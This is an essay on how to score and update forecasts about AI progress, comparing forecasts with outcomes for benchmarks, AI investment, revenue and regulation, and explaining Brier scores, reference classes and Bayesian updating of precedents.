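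Lower scores are better under this formula, so forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% will score 0.09 on average. Saying 0% raises the average to 0.10, and saying 30% raises it to 0.13.

Some studies use an older version that gives scores twice as large. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the best forecaster in one year of a US intelligence tournament scored 0.14 on the older scale, which is 0.07 on this one.

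### Why each component needs its own score

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 40 proposed AI laws a 5% chance of passing, and none passes. The same forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance, and AI reaches all ten. The average Brier score is 0.16, better than the 0.25 from giving every event a 50% chance, even though the capability forecasts were terrible. Scored separately, the regulation forecasts get 0.0025 and the capability forecasts get 0.81.

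A good score on regulation forecasts is weak evidence of skill, because anyone can get one by predicting that bills will fail. A fairer test is whether the forecaster beats a simple rule, such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues", on the same questions.

A large study of forecasting platforms found a similar problem with averages, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Overall, about a million forecasts closely matched how often events happened, but forecasters consistently overestimated or underestimated outcomes in some high-stakes areas.

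For quantities such as capex, a forecaster can divide the outcome by the median forecast. A result of 1.5 means the outcome was 50% higher than the median forecast. Counting how many outcomes fell inside the stated ranges is also useful, because a median can be close by luck.

### Capability: mostly too low, with exceptions

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have answers so far. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave 8.6%. If the question had been yes-or-no, those forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect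 and 1 is the worst possible.

Both groups also underestimated AI on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Across these benchmarks and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These errors did not come from a general habit of expecting slow progress, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured.

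Later surveys asked about shorter periods. The table shows median forecasts from AI Digest's survey of 421 people, who answered around the end of 2024, and from experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

| Survey | Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest | RE-Bench (machine learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
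| AI Digest | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | METR's longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours |

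The AI Digest results, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, are the best in this record. The respondents followed AI closely, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Some explained their low Cybench forecasts by saying the tasks were hard, without extrapolating the existing trend.

They did less well on whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

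The programming forecast failed soon after the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert did not expect AI to score 33% on the test until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already done so. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The time horizon question is still open. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had come close to the experts' year-end median by 8 May, while people were still answering.

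Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and also found most of them too low. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who expected developments within six months that typically took six to 18 months.

Some other forecasts were also too high. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the best actual score at 74.5%.

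### Investment: too low three years running

Wall Street analysts have underestimated AI spending every year since the boom began. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that analysts expected the largest builders' capital spending to grow by about 20% in both 2024 and 2025, and that they forecast a total of $527 billion for 2026. The table compares these forecasts with spending figures from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* and with a simple rule that assumes each year's growth will match the previous year's.

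| Year | Growth analysts expected | Previous year's growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 20% | −3% | 56% |
| 2025 | About 20% | 56% | 73% |
| 2026 | About 27% | 73% | 87% (latest estimate) |

In 2025 and 2026, spending was 44% and 47% higher than analysts expected, but only 10% and 8% higher than the simple rule predicted. The rule did much worse than the analysts in 2024, when the boom began, and it will fail again when the boom ends.

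The companies' own plans predicted spending much more accurately than the analysts' forecasts, but no more accurately than the simple rule. In August 2025, according to Morningstar's *A 400 billion bonanza*, analysts expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend $402 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the companies' plans at over $640 billion in January 2026 and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. If the companies spend as they now expect, the January figure was about 12% too low.

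Barron's' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) found that analysts had raised their 2027 spending forecasts for the five largest builders by an average of 183% since first making them, compared with 33% in a typical year of the past decade. A forecaster could use the 33% as a base rate for how far analysts' early estimates fall short, but adding 183% to the next estimate would assume that the boom continues.

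### Adoption: good on users, poor on revenue

Few forecasts of AI adoption have been scored. The best record comes from US businesses, whose plans for the next six months matched their later use quite closely in 2025 and 2026. Revenue, which depends on adoption, was much harder to predict. The median AI Digest forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion.

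Part of that error came from an old starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure. The same growth from Epoch AI's figure would have given about $22 billion. The old starting figure therefore explains a little under half of the shortfall, and faster growth than forecast explains the rest.

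Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue by a wide margin. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high, whereas the group's median was too high on only one of the five benchmarks.

### Regulation: hardly any scored forecasts

Regulation has no comparable record. The State of AI Report, a yearly review whose authors grade their own predictions, forecast in 2025 that President Trump would issue an executive order against state AI laws. The authors later marked this "partial". The forecast gave no probability, so it has no Brier score, and it concerned an executive order rather than a law.

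A related question in the AI Digest survey concerned public opinion, which may influence legislators. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6%.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that well-known AI forecasters have a much better record on technology than on politics and culture, and that methods suited to technology can give wrong answers about politics. Nardo's main example is a single case, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, but nothing in the scored surveys contradicts the argument. Forecasters who want to test their own regulation forecasts will have to create the evidence, for instance by forecasting dozens of bills in different legislatures. If they give 20 unrelated bills a 10% chance each, they should expect about two to pass.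 If 10% were right, five or more would pass only about 4% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that 10% was too low.

### Few independent questions

Forecasters usually underestimated capability and investment, badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Making every forecast more dramatic would therefore improve some and worsen others.

Much of this evidence also comes from the same few events. A single new model can raise the scores on all five AI Digest benchmarks, and one boom produced all three years of capex errors. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as this many independent questions:

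n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With five benchmarks and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the answer is about 1.5.

Even long lists of questions can be inconclusive. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters did slightly better than a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. But scores varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. Questions also take years to resolve. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) counts 111 questions commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had a clear answer by mid-2023.

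AI forecasters may make it practical to forecast hundreds of narrow questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts, which connect the four components, among the remaining challenges.

None of these surveys tested separate reference classes as a method. The best evidence that reference classes help comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the US intelligence tournament. For each forecast, its trained forecasters recorded which principles from their training they had used, and Kokotajlo reports that comparing with past cases was the only principle significantly associated with better results. Most of those questions concerned political events less than a year away. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended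 the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow changes or rare events.

### Writing down what would count against a precedent

One bad score does not show that a precedent has failed, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Before the result is known, forecasters should record which measure they will use, when they will check it, and which results the precedent makes unlikely. They also need a rival precedent under which those results would be more likely. Without one, they can't tell whether a surprising result is evidence for a different view or just chance.

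A forecaster can rule out very little with a small reference class. If the AI investment boom is like a random draw from the same distribution as six earlier upswings, it has a 1 in 7 chance of outlasting all of them. With n past cases, the chance is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a forecaster would need 49 cases before the chance of a new record fell to 2%.

The check also has to come when the rival precedents imply different outcomes. None of the six upswings ended within five years, so rising AI spending in 2027, five years after the boom began, would fit them as well as it fits the whole eras of building that lasted decades. A boom still going after 2030 would be more informative, because only one of the six upswings lasted that long, compared with three of the four eras. A forecaster who had given the two classes equal weight would then lower the upswings' weight from 50% to 18%.

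### Updating confidence in the precedent

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, as in the OpenAI example:

confidence afterwards = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the forecaster's confidence in the precedent before the result, a is the chance of the result if the precedent holds, and b is its chance if the precedent does not hold. Suppose the forecaster is 80% confident, and sees a result that had a 2% chance if the precedent holds and a 20% chance if it does not:

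0.8 × 0.02 ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.016 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 29%

The answer depends as much on b as on a:

| Chance of the result if the precedent does not hold | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2% | 80% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 14% |

At 29% confidence in the precedent, the forecaster should stop using it as the main guide but still give it some weight. A second, independent result of the same kind would reduce that confidence to about 4%, and dropping the precedent would then make little difference to the forecast. Another benchmark score from the same AI model would not count as independent.

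A fixed rule, such as abandoning any precedent after a 2% event, would cause too many false alarms. If the forecaster checks four sound precedents every quarter, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one such event within a year is 28%.

For regulation, the passage of a law is much stronger evidence than its absence. The six earlier technologies implied a 3% chance of a general federal law within two years, and the three that eventually got a law implied 16%. If a forecaster has 80% confidence in the larger class, a law within two years would lower it to 43%, but two years without one would raise it only to 82%. Forecasts based on a precedent for slow regulation can therefore be right for years without providing much evidence that the precedent is sound.

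Before concluding that the precedent has failed, the forecaster should check for ordinary mistakes, such as the outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey. Correcting the starting level may be enough to fix the forecast.

### Rescuing a favourite class

People often defend a failed precedent by adjusting it after they see the result, for example by changing the measure. Suppose someone uses electrification to predict that few workers will use AI. On learning that 45% do, they point out that people use it in only 6.3% of working hours. The original forecast still failed, even though working hours may well be the better measure for the next one.

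Forecasters can legitimately correct a forecast if they publish both versions. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it found that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the scenario's published graph, which contained an error. Reporting only the first figure would have hidden that growth was slower than the published graph had predicted.

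Moving the start date has a similar effect. If the AI boom began in 2022, five of the six past upswings imply a peak by 2030. If spending is still rising in 2031, someone could decide that the boom began in 2024 instead, which would make it appear on schedule.

When a precedent fails, a forecaster can switch to another reference class and keep the same conclusion. This way of saving a forecast is the hardest to notice. An investor who predicts a crash based on the railway boom might, when none comes, cite the telecoms boom instead and predict a crash a few years later. An optimist can likewise switch from electricity to the internet. If no result would have changed the conclusion, it wasn't based on the precedents.

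A replacement class should account for the results that counted against the old one and produce a new forecast that could fail. The old forecast should stay in the record with its original score. Otherwise a forecaster who keeps changing classes will seem never to have been wrong.

### When to change the other components

Replacing one reference class should change another component's forecast if the failure undermines an assumption both rely on, or if the two forecasts are linked. For example, a capability precedent might fail because AI has begun to do much of the research, which METR's findings at Anthropic suggest may be happening. That would also weaken adoption precedents that assume people will do all the work of connecting new software.

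Conditional forecasts give the size of the change. In the earlier example, fast adoption had a 60% chance if capability grew fast and a 10% chance if it did not. If confidence in a precedent for ordinary capability growth falls from 80% to 29%, and the only alternative is fast growth, then the chance of fast growth rises from 20% to 71%. The forecast for fast adoption rises from 20% to

0.71 × 60% + 0.29 × 10% ≈ 46%

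This assumes that the 60% and 10% figures still hold. If the new evidence also suggests that AI can reorganise a firm's work, the 60% figure may need to rise.

Some failures should change the forecast for only one component. If Congress passed a reporting law sooner than expected because of a deal over the defence bill, the forecaster would need to rethink the regulation precedent but would have little reason to expect different benchmark scores. Similarly, OpenAI's early lead over the path to its revenue target makes the record of past companies a weaker guide to AI revenue. This affects the accounting check on investment but doesn't make a treaty any more likely.
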